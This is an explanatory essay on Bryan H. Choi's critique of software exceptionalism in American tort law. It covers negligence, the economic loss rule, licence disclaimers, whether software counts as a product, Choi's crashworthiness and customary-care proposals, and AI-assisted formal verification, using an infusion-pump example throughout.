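# Bryan H. Choi's critique of software exceptionalism in tort law

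## Choi's claim that software has escaped tort liability

Software exceptionalism is the treatment of software as exempt from the duties that tort law places on other activities. Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury and recover money for it. Carmakers, surgeons and homeowners with icy front steps all face the prospect of such suits. The legal scholar Bryan H. Choi has argued since 2019 that people who write software mostly do not, and that the usual reasons for exempting them are poor.

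Choi is an associate professor of law at the University of Colorado. According to his curriculum vitae, his first degree was in computer science, and he held posts in both law and computer science at Ohio State University from 2016 to 2025. There he taught computer scientists a course called "Designing Cyber-Physical Systems for Tort Liability Law". Cyber-physical systems are machines, such as self-driving cars, in which software moves physical objects. His curriculum vitae also lists him as an adviser, since 2025, to the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. The Institute is a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics whose summaries of the law American courts often follow.

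### How courts decide who pays for an accident

Most accident cases depend on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take due care. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, divides a negligence claim into duty, breach, factual and proximate cause, and injury. The plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

Duty is seldom in dispute, because modern courts read it as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Occasionally, though, a court rules that the defendant owed the plaintiff no duty, as some courts have ruled for landowners and trespassers. A whole category of claims then falls outside negligence, however careless the defendant was. The jury ordinarily decides breach by comparing what the defendant did with what a reasonably prudent person would have done, a standard called reasonable care. A newly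 licensed teenager must drive as carefully as anyone else. An industry's usual practice counts as evidence, but a jury can decide that the entire industry is careless.

Factual cause means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Proximate cause rules out liability for harms that are too remote or unforeseeable. The plaintiff must also have suffered an injury, typically bodily harm or property damage. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not committed a tort. Courts often dismiss claims for financial loss alone, and this restriction has mattered a great deal for software.

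Suppose that a coding error makes a hospital infusion pump deliver ten times the prescribed dose, and the patient dies. The injury is clear, engineers can probably trace the overdose to the error, and the manufacturer could hardly deny that it owed the patient a duty of care. The remaining question is breach, which depends on whether a reasonably prudent programmer would have caught the error. Choi argues that American courts and commentators have avoided such questions for decades.

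Strict liability makes the defendant pay without proof that anyone was careless. For example, someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a person, even if the cage was sound. Modern products liability, which holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries from defective products, also began as strict liability. Lawyers sort the defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plans, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a million. A design defect is in the plans themselves, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger or how to avoid it.

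Courts still apply something close to strict liability to manufacturing defects. For design defects, they have moved back towards reasonableness. They commonly ask whether the maker could have chosen a safer design at reasonable cost, which is very close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. Choi thinks most of products liability law now resembles negligence in this way. In his view, the main remaining difference is the legal fiction that a product can be at fault independently of the people who made it, and he distrusts this fiction because it draws attention away from their conduct.

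Copying code introduces practically no errors, so a bug usually appears in every copy and looks like a design defect. Because of the retreat from strict liability for such defects, a plaintiff who persuades a court to treat software as a product may still end up arguing about reasonable care.

### What Choi says happened

Choi wrote in *Crashworthy Code* (2019) that software failures had for decades "escaped scrutiny for tort liability". He was more specific in *Software As a Profession* (2019), where he complained that discussions of software liability have avoided assessing what reasonable care requires of people who write software for a living. He argued that courts and commentators have looked for ways around the question, such as immunity, strict liability and cyber insurance.

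Immunity leaves the loss with the victim, strict liability moves it to the maker, and insurance spreads it over everyone who pays premiums. None of the three requires anyone to find out how the developers did their work.

In her review of *Crashworthy Code* for the online journal Jotwell, Margot Kaminski describes how Choi divides commentators into three camps. Those in the first, which he calls consumer protectionism, think companies should pay for their autonomous machines' accidents because they are best placed to prevent accidents and spread the cost. They tend to favor strict liability or no-fault insurance, neither of which Choi thinks is practicable. Supporters of technology protectionism fear that heavy damages will stop valuable innovation, so they call for immunity, often with some administrative oversight. Doctrinal conventionalism is the view that existing tort law will manage.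 Choi has some sympathy with it, but he is more interested in how the law will manage, and he finds the conventional answer to that question inadequate.

Congress has never given software makers a general exemption from negligence suits. The closest law is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars claims that treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It would not protect the maker of the infusion pump. Its protection for online services has also narrowed, as a growing number of courts now allow suits over features of a service's own design, such as addictive ones.

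The record supports Choi's claim fairly well for financial losses. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, reports that since the mid-1990s courts have left software disputes mainly to contract law, particularly where nobody suffered physical harm, and that software licences then leave customers with little or no remedy. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, similarly starts from the premise that tort law does not generally make developers pay for the economic injuries that bad code causes. That agreement carries some weight because Musser rejects as misconceived the usual reformers' favourite proposal, a duty to eliminate security vulnerabilities but not other flaws. The pattern is also old, as courts had not yet applied strict products liability to software when Turner and Richardson (1999) wrote *Software Defect Classes and No-fault Liability*.

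"Escaped" is a little too strong to describe every case. Choi cites scholars who found that courts were inconsistent and sometimes strained to find a remedy that a strict reading of the contract would have denied. Data breach suits have also become a notable exception to the usual bar on recovering purely financial losses.

Kaminski contrasts a laptop that loses the latest version of an article with a self-driving lawn mower that runs over its owner's foot. For a long time most software was of the laptop kind. If it seldom hurt anyone physically, the shortage of judgments against developers for bodily injury may reflect only the ordinary limits of tort law, not special favour to software. Developers may also have paid settlements, which leave no ruling behind. Choi's argument does not depend on a large number of past injuries, however. *Crashworthy Code* is about self-driving cars, delivery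 drones and networked medical devices, whose errors can injure or kill people, and he observes that they have arrived without any consensus on how tort law should treat them.

Some litigants have asked courts to treat software developers as professionals, like doctors and lawyers. Choi's 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, reports that every court to consider the question has refused. Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, a guide for technology companies, describes the rejection as almost universal. In the leading case, Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital (1992), a federal court in New Jersey listed the marks of a profession, including licensing and a system of discipline, and found that software developers lacked them.

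These rulings do not exempt developers from tort liability. They leave developers subject to ordinary reasonable care, a standard under which a jury can find a whole industry's customary practices negligent. That standard is demanding, but if Choi is right, courts have hardly begun to specify what it requires of a programmer. *Tainted Source Code* describes a division between scholars who think that a meaningful standard of "reasonableness" for software is possible and those who worry that it is not, and Choi places his own earlier work in the second group.

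### Rarely liable, immune, and rightly immune

Choi asserts that courts rarely hold software developers liable, but he denies that developers are legally immune or that they ought to be.

Software developers have no immunity from tort claims, although people often write as if they did. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, for instance, refers to a "liability shield for software" that has held for decades. An immunity bars a claim whatever the facts, as the now largely abandoned rule of charitable immunity once barred negligence suits against charities. A statutory shield would last until a legislature repealed it, but a judge can end the courts' habit of avoiding negligence claims against developers in the next suitable case. Choi accordingly writes that courts need not wait for legislation before allowing such claims against AI developers.

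The distinction may be little comfort to a plaintiff who has lost only money and who clicked through a licence that disclaimed all liability, because the result is much the same as immunity. But these obstacles arise from the type of loss and the contract, so a boiler manufacturer can raise them too. They also have little effect on the claim of the patient with the faulty pump.

The view that software should be immune from tort liability has serious defenders, especially for open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free. *Tainted Source Code* cites a 2024 review of the legal scholarship, by Maia Hamin, Sara Ann Brackett and Trey Herr, in which no article endorsed liability for open-source developers. The White House took a similar position in its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, which said that vendors should be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, but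 that open-source developers whose components end up in commercial products should not. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, replies that the public benefits of donated code do not offset the ordinary reasons for requiring due care. He would, however, allow a narrow immunity for purely academic publication of source code, where the code's value as expression outweighs what it does when run.

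The label "software exceptionalism" describes what Choi criticises, but it does not appear in the abstracts of *Crashworthy Code* or *Tainted Source Code*. The abstract of the 2026 essay uses a narrower phrase, "open-source exceptionalism", for a notion that Choi traces to the discredited theory of charitable immunity. The broader label can mislead, because Choi does think that software is exceptional in one respect. In Kaminski's summary, Choi regards software as exceptional in the way it crashes but not in the harms it causes. Programmers cannot guarantee code that never fails, so a law that required this would be impossible to satisfy. Choi rejects the inference that programmers should therefore owe no duty of care.

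### The order of the argument

Choi has developed this position over seven years. *Crashworthy Code* (2019) proposes a duty to make software failures safer, since manufacturers cannot prevent them all. *Software As a Profession* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2020) would have courts judge developers by the accepted practices of their field, and the 2021 column makes that case to programmers. In *Institutional Choice for Software Safety Standards* (2022), Choi warns that federal agencies are not a complete solution. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2024) makes a similar complaint about the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose guidelines some lawmakers hoped to use as a shield against liability. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi doubts that AI developers should have the same professional standard and prefers strict liability for now, but *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*,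 from later that year, makes fault the starting point. *Tainted Source Code* (2025) argues for liability for donated code by analogy with donated food and blood, and *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to publicly released AI models.

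## The economic loss rule, contract disclaimers and whether software is a product

American courts have rejected many claims over bad code under general rules about financial loss and contracts. Musser points to cases collected in Choi's *Crashworthy Code* in which judges dismissed claims because the harm was economic. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi treats the choice between contract law and tort law as the threshold question for software harms. Products liability claims also raise the question of whether software is a "product".

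The infusion pump with the coding error shows how much each obstacle matters. Suppose the patient survives the overdose but spends a month in intensive care, with $300,000 in medical bills and $40,000 in lost wages. The hospital takes every pump of that model out of service, cancels treatments and loses $2 million in billings. It bought the pumps from the manufacturer, which also wrote the software.

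### Losses that are only financial

The economic loss rule usually bars people from recovering damages in negligence for financial loss that involves no bodily injury or property damage. The American Law Institute states that people have "no general duty to avoid the unintentional infliction of economic loss". The rule does not cover deliberate wrongs such as fraud. It also does not cover the patient's bills and lost wages, because courts compensate financial losses that arise out of a physical injury, as Choi explains. The patient can therefore claim the full $340,000. The rule would usually bar the hospital's claim for lost billing, which is a purely financial loss because the bug hurt a patient but did not damage the hospital's property.

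Musser distinguishes two justifications for the economic loss rule. In cases between strangers, courts worry that liability would have no limit. A collapsing crane damages a limited number of cars, but if it closes the street, every shop in the district may lose a day's trade. Software can spread losses much further. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike shut down computers in many industries. Musser puts the losses at about $10 billion and notes that the disruption reached far beyond CrowdStrike's own users. Choi adds that financial losses are diffuse and hard to quantify.

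Courts prefer to allocate losses between contracting parties as their contract does. In East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval (1986), companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines, which had malfunctioned and damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that the charterers could not recover repair costs or lost income in tort, reasoning that commercial parties can deal with such losses through warranties. A hospital with idle pumps is in much the same position as the charterers.

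The economic loss rule is general, but it has protected software more than most goods because a program that controls no machinery can usually cause only financial loss. Musser concludes that the rule gives developers of such programs something close to immunity.

Courts have been more receptive to tort claims when code controls a physical device. Musser's examples include a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a truck that stalled in an intersection because of a chip in its fuel system. South Carolina's supreme court also accepted that a family could in principle bring a design claim over a baby monitor whose alarm had failed, but the family lost because its expert evidence on the software was inadequate.

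Choi names three exceptions to the economic loss rule. A minority of courts allow recovery where they can limit it in some identifiable way. In People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail (1985), for example, New Jersey's supreme court let an airline sue for lost business after a chemical fire in a nearby rail yard forced the evacuation of its terminal. The court reasoned that the defendants could have foreseen harm to that particular neighbour. States vary considerably on this. When customers sued the retailer Target over a data breach, a federal court examined the law of eleven states and found that the rule did not, on its face, bar the claims in six of them.

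The exception Choi notes for data breach cases has limited value against developers. He cites Sharkey's *Can Data Breach Claims Survive the Economic Loss Rule?* (2017), which observed that courts were allowing recovery in such cases and argued that the decisions could substitute for public regulation. But according to *The Economic Loss Doctrine & Data Breach Litigation*, the usual defendant is a company that controlled or processed the stolen data. That company may have used the flawed software without writing it.

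The exception for professional malpractice could matter more. It lets a client sue a lawyer for a purely financial loss even though the two have a contract. Courts have refused to treat developers as professionals, as Choi recounted in his Communications of the ACM column, so the hospital cannot use this exception. The refusals affect the standard of care and also leave developers protected by the economic loss rule. If courts accepted Choi's proposal to judge developers as professionals, they would have a reason to reconsider claims for purely financial loss as well.

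Choi's case does not depend on curtailing the economic loss rule or abolishing it for software, though some advocates of software liability want legislators or courts to do so. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* he lists the rule among the ordinary limits of negligence, which he describes as a remedy "not meant to repair all social harms".

### What a contract can take away

Even in a state with a generous version of the economic loss rule, the hospital would have to overcome the terms of its own contract. The main source of law here is Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales of goods that nearly every state has adopted. Courts disagree about whether software is a good or a service, as Gottlieb's *Installation Failure* explains. They usually ask which element predominates in the transaction, and a pump containing software is plainly a good.

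When a merchant sells goods, the Code adds an implied promise that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. Section 2-316 lets the seller remove this promise, usually by offering the goods "as is" or "with all faults". The wording must be specific and conspicuous, as Jones Day's *Be Wary of Warranties for Software Design* (2018) warns suppliers.

Section 2-719 lets a contract restrict the buyer to a repair or refund and exclude consequential damages, which are losses that follow from the failure, such as missed revenue. Subsection (3) forbids an exclusion that is unconscionable, or grossly unfair. An exclusion is presumptively unconscionable when consumer goods injure someone, but not when the loss is commercial.

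Suppose the pump contract excludes consequential damages and caps the manufacturer's liability at the $90,000 the hospital paid in the past year. The exclusion probably defeats the whole $2 million claim. If a court struck out the exclusion, the cap would still limit the hospital's recovery to 4.5 per cent of its loss.

Washington's supreme court reached a similar result in M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software (2000). A bug in bidding software led a building contractor to submit a bid that was $1.95 million too low. Timberline had already sent a newer version to some other customers who had encountered the same bug. The court still enforced the licence, which limited damages to the price of the software.

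Vendors seldom make promises that could offset these terms. Musser cites a 2008 article by Michael Scott, who found no reported decision clearly holding that a software vendor had breached an express warranty. Federal regulators sometimes penalise companies for poor security, but those penalties do not compensate customers.

Choi reports that scholars have recently attacked broad disclaimers as contrary to public policy or asked legislatures to invalidate them. The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy included a narrower pledge, to support a law that would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability.

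The patient, however, signed nothing, and a contract does not normally bind a stranger to it. Sanchez (2025), in *Are Apps Products?*, recounts that nineteenth-century courts required privity, a direct contractual relationship, before a consumer could sue a manufacturer. Mass production made privity almost impossible to establish, because consumers bought from retailers. In MacPherson v. Buick (1916), New York's highest court dropped this requirement for products reasonably certain to endanger life and limb if made carelessly. The patient can therefore sue the pump's manufacturer without a contract, and the manufacturer cannot use the hospital's disclaimer as a defence.

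The answer is less certain for an injured person who accepted the licence. Suppose a diabetic downloads an insulin calculator, clicks to waive all claims and then takes a wrong dose it recommends. Musser notes that an enforceable waiver can cancel even the duty to avoid causing physical injury. A court might refuse to enforce this one because the user could not bargain over it. The user would have a stronger argument against the waiver if the calculator counted as a product, because under the American Law Institute's restatement of products liability, a waiver does not defeat an otherwise valid claim for bodily injury caused by a new product.

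### Whether financial loss belongs in contract

There is a good argument for making the hospital rely on its contract. The hospital knows far better than the manufacturer what an idle pump will cost it. It can keep spare pumps, buy insurance against interruptions or pay extra for a stronger warranty. If the manufacturer had to cover every customer's lost revenue, it would raise its price for everyone, and small clinics would in effect help insure the income of large hospitals.

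This argument assumes that the buyer can choose. A hospital chain ordering 5,000 pumps may be able to negotiate the liability cap, but a dentist who installs billing software can only accept the terms or go without. Musser objects that courts routinely enforce disclaimers even in such take-it-or-leave-it contracts, without examining carefully whether they are unconscionable. Buyers also have little way to judge how many bugs a program contains, so they can hardly tell whether the price is fair given the risk.

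Musser would allow some tort claims for financial loss, under a standard like the one for professional malpractice. Only parties in "near-privity" with the developer could bring them, meaning those with a contract or a nearly contractual relationship. Under this rule, CrowdStrike's customers could sue over a carelessly tested update, but a traveller stranded by an airline's computer failure could not.

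He prefers this limit to the common proposal that developers be liable only for security vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. Under that proposal, CrowdStrike would escape liability because no attacker was involved. Linkos Group, a Ukrainian maker of accounting software, could be held liable because Russian-backed hackers used its product to spread the NotPetya malware in 2017. Yet according to Musser, commentators largely agree that CrowdStrike cut corners and that Linkos almost certainly could not have prevented the attack.

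Near-privity addresses the fear of boundless liability well, since a developer knows roughly who its customers are. It does less about disclaimers, because a developer could ask those customers to waive the new duty in the licence. Courts or legislatures would therefore also have to restrict such waivers. They could do so for standard forms while still enforcing terms that two businesses had negotiated. The argument for leaving liability to contract is strong for negotiated deals, but it does not justify the protection that developers now get from licences their customers could not change.

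### Whether software is a product

Neither the economic loss rule nor the hospital's contract bars the patient's claim. If the patient sues in negligence, they need not show that the pump or its software is a product, because the claim concerns the manufacturer's conduct. But a plaintiff who sues in products liability must first show that what caused the injury was a product.

The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Personal property means movable things as opposed to land. Other items, such as electricity, can also count as products if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way, but services cannot. Bexis (2023), writing on a blog about drug and medical device litigation, reads the definition as limited to physical things. The infusion pump meets even that strict reading,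 and its software is part of the pump. The insulin calculator, which the user downloads to a phone, is much harder to classify.

Reed Smith's *Courts redefining software as product generates new risks* lists the traditional reasons for excluding software. It is intangible, vendors often license it instead of selling it, and its defects resemble poor service or a broken contract more than faulty manufacture. The licensing argument is weak, because a leased car is still a product. Intangibility is not decisive either, because some courts have treated electricity as a product. The comparison with a service is stronger when the supplier runs the software on its own computers and changes it every week.

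Courts also distinguish products from ideas and information. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. The court remarked in passing that software that fails to yield the result it was designed for might be a product. Lubin (2025) surveyed all fifty states in *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs* and found that some tie the definition of a product to tangibility, others define it more broadly, and others have no definition. Sanchez reports that no American appeals court has directly decided whether consumer software is a product.

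In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), an influential appeals ruling on app design, the court did not need to decide whether Snapchat was a product because the claim was for negligence. Parents had sued over a 2017 crash that killed three young men after their car had reached 123 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat and used a filter that displayed the user's speed. The parents claimed that Snap had carelessly designed an app that encouraged dangerous driving. The court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the claim concerned the company's own design rather than anything a user had posted.

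Trial courts have since begun to examine apps feature by feature. In litigation over teenagers' use of social media, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that entire apps were products. She instead asked whether each function was more like a physical object, a service, or ideas and expression. She let the plaintiffs proceed on particular functions that resembled tangible property, including parental controls, age verification and limits on screen time.

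According to Sanchez, other courts drew on this approach in 2024 when they allowed products liability claims over the Uber and Grindr apps. The Uber passengers had sued over sexual assaults, and the court found the app similar enough to tangible property. Berbari and Laws describe another 2024 case, Doe v. Lyft, in which a passenger alleged that the app had approved a driver whose photograph did not match his licence. The federal court in Kansas also refused to hold that software is always a product or never one. Bexis (2025) reported that the old consensus against treating software as a product was shifting.

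The feature-by-feature approach would probably help the diabetic, whose complaint is about the calculation, not anything the app published. But it also leaves room for dispute over where one feature ends and another begins. Sanchez proposes a simpler test, which treats an app or feature as a product if it has an interface or user experience intended for consumers. That test would cover the insulin calculator, but it offers little guidance on code that runs without the consumer seeing it.

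The European Union has settled the question with Directive 2024/2853, whose preamble specifies that "software is a product for the purposes of applying no-fault liability". The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but not to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Lubin presents the contrast as evidence that the United States has failed to modernise its law.

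The contrast is substantial for bodily injury. Under the directive, the diabetic would have to prove that the calculator was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless, and the waiver would have no effect. A court could therefore award compensation without asking how the programmers worked, the question Choi wants American courts to ask. The hospital could not recover its $2 million under the directive, however, because it covers bodily and psychological injury and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss.

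## Whether unavoidable defects excuse software developers

The infusion pump's manufacturer has another defence against the patient's negligence claim, which is that nobody can write perfect software. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Complex code always contains errors.
2. No amount of testing removes them all.
3. Nobody should be liable for harm that care cannot prevent.
4. Therefore developers should not be liable for the harm their errors cause.

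Choi accepts the premises about errors and testing but rejects the conclusion.

Even if some errors survive any amount of care, the one that hurt the patient may have been preventable, and the defence would not excuse it. Surgeons cannot save everyone, but a surgeon who leaves a clamp inside a patient is still liable. Choi does not rely on this objection, because he doubts that juries can tell which errors care would have prevented.

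### Why careful programmers make basic mistakes

Suppose one routine in the pump calculates the flow rate from two numbers, each 32 bits long. There are about 18 billion billion possible pairs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. The complete program's behavior also depends on which buttons the nurse pressed and in what order, on the battery, and on the timing of signals from the sensors. Testers can only try a sample of the possibilities, so the program may still contain errors even if it passes every test.

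Choi attributes unavoidable defects to complexity. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* cites an expert consensus that the "essential complexity" of software is beyond conventional engineering methods. A bridge builder can allow for small mistakes by choosing a beam twice as strong as the load requires. Programmers have no general equivalent, since one wrong character can turn a dose of 5 into 50.

In *Crashworthy Code*, Choi argues that this property of software "defies conventional judicial methods of assessing reasonableness", as Kaminski quotes him in Jotwell. A company could spend any amount on quality assurance and "still emerge with errors so basic a jury would be appalled". A misplaced decimal point looks inexcusable once an expert shows it to a jury, but the programmers had to find it in perhaps 200,000 lines of code.

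Choi also predicts that damages for failing to prevent crashes will not improve software quality and will delay machines such as self-driving cars. The complexity argument does not establish this, because a company facing such damages might test for twice as long and remove half the errors it would otherwise have shipped, even if it never found them all. The argument better supports the narrower point that juries will often be unable to tell a careful company whose software has a bad error from a careless one.

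### A duty to make crashes safer

Carmakers once had a comparable defence. In Evans v. General Motors (1966), the plaintiff complained that a car's frame gave too little protection against a side impact. A federal appeals court in Chicago reasoned that the manufacturer only had to make the car fit for its intended purpose, which did not include collisions. The court left collision safety to legislatures.

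Another federal appeals court disagreed in Larsen v. General Motors (1968). Hoenig (1981), in *Resolution of "Crashworthiness" Design Claims*, recounts that after a frontal collision, the driver of a 1963 Corvair alleged that the steering shaft had shot backwards and struck his head. He complained that other cars had designs that protected drivers from this injury, not that the steering had caused the collision. General Motors replied that it had no duty to design a car that was safe to occupy during a collision.

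The court called collisions a "frequent and inevitable contingency of normal automobile use". It noted that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some time in an accident that injured or killed someone. The court treated this inevitability as a reason to impose a duty on carmakers rather than excuse them. They had to take reasonable care not to expose people to an unreasonable risk of injury in a collision, a doctrine now known as crashworthiness.

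The court did not require cars to be accident-proof or able to float. It also limited damages to the "enhanced injury", the harm beyond what the same collision would have caused in a properly designed car. Courts disagreed about the two decisions for several years, and the Chicago court itself abandoned Evans in 1977. The duty still had limits. In Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk (1974), an appeals court refused to hold Volkswagen liable after one of its snub-nosed vans hit a pole at about 40 miles per hour. The plaintiff's experts had said the company should have built the van like an ordinary passenger car.

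Choi proposes the same kind of duty for code that controls physical machines. He argues that manufacturers have "analogous opportunities" to limit the harm between the start and end of a software failure. Courts would then examine only whether the design included adequate fault tolerance, which keeps a system safe after part of it has failed. They would not have to decide whether the manufacturer should have prevented the original error.

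Engineers have several ways to do this. They can add a second processor that watches the main one and forces the machine into a safe state if something goes wrong. They can make the program check its own result and, if the check fails, return to an earlier state and try a different routine. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same function and the system takes a majority vote. Engineers can also run the same program on readings from separate sensors and compare the results.

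Suppose a separate chip in the infusion pump, with its own flow sensor, stops the pump whenever the flow exceeds twice the rate the nurse entered. The coding error still occurs, but the chip cuts off the drug within seconds, and the patient needs only a day of observation at a cost of $15,000. If the manufacturer carelessly left out this chip, it would owe $325,000, the difference between that cost and the patient's actual loss of $340,000. The patient would have to prove how much less the overdose would have hurt them with the chip in place, as Hoenig says claimants must do in car cases, but not that a reasonable programmer would have caught the error.

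The chip would not help with an error that raised the dose by half, which could still kill a frail patient. Stopping the pump can also be dangerous, because some patients need a drug continuously to maintain their blood pressure. Backup software may contain the same mistakes as the original. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

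Choi's rule also leaves the jury to decide how much fault tolerance is adequate. Hoenig made a similar complaint about cars. He thought a duty to minimise injuries was too "amorphous" for manufacturers to know in advance what the law required. This objection is weaker when the missing safeguard is simple and cheap. A jury can understand why a pump should have a dose limit without understanding the code that calculates the dose.

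### Judging developers by the customs of their field

In a later article, *Software As a Profession*, Choi argues that courts should judge developers' work by customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers, instead of reasonable care. Under customary care, the jury may decide only whether the defendant followed practices that others in the field accept, even if only a minority school of thought accepts them. Experts usually have to testify about what those practices are.

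Choi regards customary care, the standard applied to professionals, as a form of deference. Doctors lose patients and lawyers lose trials despite doing good work, and jurors who know the outcome can too easily blame them. A profession's customs may be stricter than a jury would be on some points and more lenient on others. Many people nevertheless assume that professionals face a stricter standard, and Kaner, in *Computer Malpractice*, warned programmers that professional standards are "much higher and much better documented".

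Choi thinks courts should defer in this way when three conditions hold: practitioners must use considerable judgment because knowledge in their field is uncertain, that uncertainty makes serious harm statistically unavoidable, and society needs the service anyway. In his column for Communications of the ACM, he explains that electricians do not qualify because they largely agree on which safety principles to follow, barbers because their work seldom injures anyone, and tiger keepers because society can do without them.

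Choi finds the same considerations in the American Law Institute's 1938 treatment of aviation. The Institute classed flying as ultrahazardous because pilots could not control aircraft reliably, accidents did serious harm, and air travel was not yet common or essential. Choi argues that courts should move to customary care once society comes to depend on such an activity, if it remains dangerous and uncertain.

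Choi doubts that AI work meets these conditions but thinks that ordinary software development does. His least convincing claim is that society needs the service. Hospitals need pump software, but few people need most mobile games. Unlike an emergency doctor, a developer can also usually decline a risky project without leaving anyone to die. Choi would let courts decide case by case who belongs to the profession, and he accepts that customs for mobile apps differ from those for machines. That makes the claim more plausible, but courts would have to make many difficult distinctions.

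Choi does not think developers need licences to count as professionals. He traces the courts' list of professional traits to early twentieth-century sociologists, who wanted to separate "gentlemanly" occupations from common ones. When courts first applied malpractice law to doctors and lawyers, professional education and ethics were still unsettled, and neither group had much prestige. Many occupations have since adopted licences and codes of ethics without persuading courts to treat them as professions. Choi expects developers to adopt a stronger code of ethics after courts recognise them as professionals, because a code that reflected actual practice could then help decide cases.

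Kaner found one clear exception to the courts' refusal to recognise computer malpractice. In Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil (1986), an Indiana appeals court held a programming firm to the skill and diligence of well-informed members of its trade. The firm knew it lacked the expertise it claimed.

Recognition would also help some injured customers because, according to Choi, a contract cannot waive a malpractice claim. The diabetic who clicked to waive all claims over the insulin calculator could therefore still sue its developer for malpractice.

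### Official guidance without a minimum

In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi argues that government standards do not deserve to be trusted as a firmer alternative to custom. Ohio, for example, passed a law in 2018 that gives businesses a defence against data breach suits if they follow a recognised framework, such as the Cybersecurity Framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

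One item in the Framework advises organisations to fix newly discovered vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks. For details, it refers to controls that call for risk reviews at an "organization-defined frequency" and repairs within "organization-defined response times". Because the Framework has no minimum requirements, one hospital could give itself three days to repair a known flaw, another could allow three hundred, and both could say that they follow it. Choi therefore calls it "quite nonsensical" to use such frameworks as a threshold for liability.

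NIST was once more ambitious. In 1965, Congress told it to develop uniform federal computing standards, and over the next decade it spent nearly four-fifths of its direct funding in this area on doing so. But it published only 27 standards, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape and punch cards. It later withdrew nearly all of its federal computing standards, except those for encryption and information security.

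Choi infers that there may be no single reasonable standard of care for software. The history gives him some support, but NIST also lacked money and staff, as federal auditors pointed out in a dozen reports. NIST's success with encryption suggests that standards can work for some parts of the field.

### Whether custom would protect careless companies

Suppose most manufacturers leave the independent dose limit out of their pumps to save $40 a unit. A jury applying a reasonable care standard could find all of them negligent. Under a customary care standard, an expert could testify that competent developers commonly omit the limit, and the patient would probably lose. The crashworthiness duty would then achieve little, because the industry could keep its own obligations low.

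Choi acknowledges that a "conspiracy of silence" among professionals could protect bad actors. He answers that malpractice law is for fields that lack a good objective way to evaluate professional judgment, where customary care at least imposes some accountability, including a minimum level of competence. This answer is reasonable for disputes about how to structure a large program, but not for the dose limit, since a jury can weigh $40 against an overdose. Choi's two proposals fit together best if courts apply reasonable care to simple safeguards and defer to custom only on difficult programming questions.

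Medicine may also be a less stable model than it appears. Choi cites Philip Peters, who argued in 2000 that courts were gradually replacing custom with reasonable care as the standard in malpractice cases. Sharma (2025) doubts that a new standard of care would be enough to reform AI development, which she thinks also requires self-governing institutions and a change of culture.

Choi reports that Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky argued in 2023 that products liability law is already flexible and sophisticated enough to handle suits over software security. Courts have managed simple cases. Kaner describes a 1991 suit against Wang Laboratories, whose employee corrupted a clinic's last backup disk during a repair and destroyed five years of records. The court let an ordinary negligence claim proceed, and a jury could judge that mistake without a theory of software complexity.

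In a 2013 case against Toyota, an Oklahoma jury awarded at least $3 million over a crash that the plaintiffs blamed on the software controlling the car's throttle. EEJournal (2013) reported that experts had studied the code for years and found that the programmers had worked around safety standards and ignored their own in-house rules. Such evidence lets a jury judge how the programmers worked without deciding whether they could have prevented every bug.

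The verdict does not fully rebut Choi's argument, however. Experts who search a large program for years will always find errors, and a jury may blame an accident on an error that did not cause it. The car's design also raised the kind of question Choi prefers, which is whether it had an adequate safeguard against software failure. A second processor could force the throttle to idle if the relevant task on the main processor died, but only after the driver next pressed or released the brake. A court could assess that safeguard without tracing the original failure to a particular line of code.

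### Machine-checked proofs

Besides testing, engineers can use formal verification to rule out errors. They state a property of a program mathematically and then prove it, so a single proof covers every input in a given range. *Crashworthy Code* discusses earlier attempts to avoid the problem of complexity by mandating formal languages in fields such as aviation and national security. Verification used to be extremely slow. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

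Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds unusual inputs to open-source code to find bugs. Nobody has to trust the model's reasoning because, as Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction*, a small, verified program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, even if the AI has made something up.

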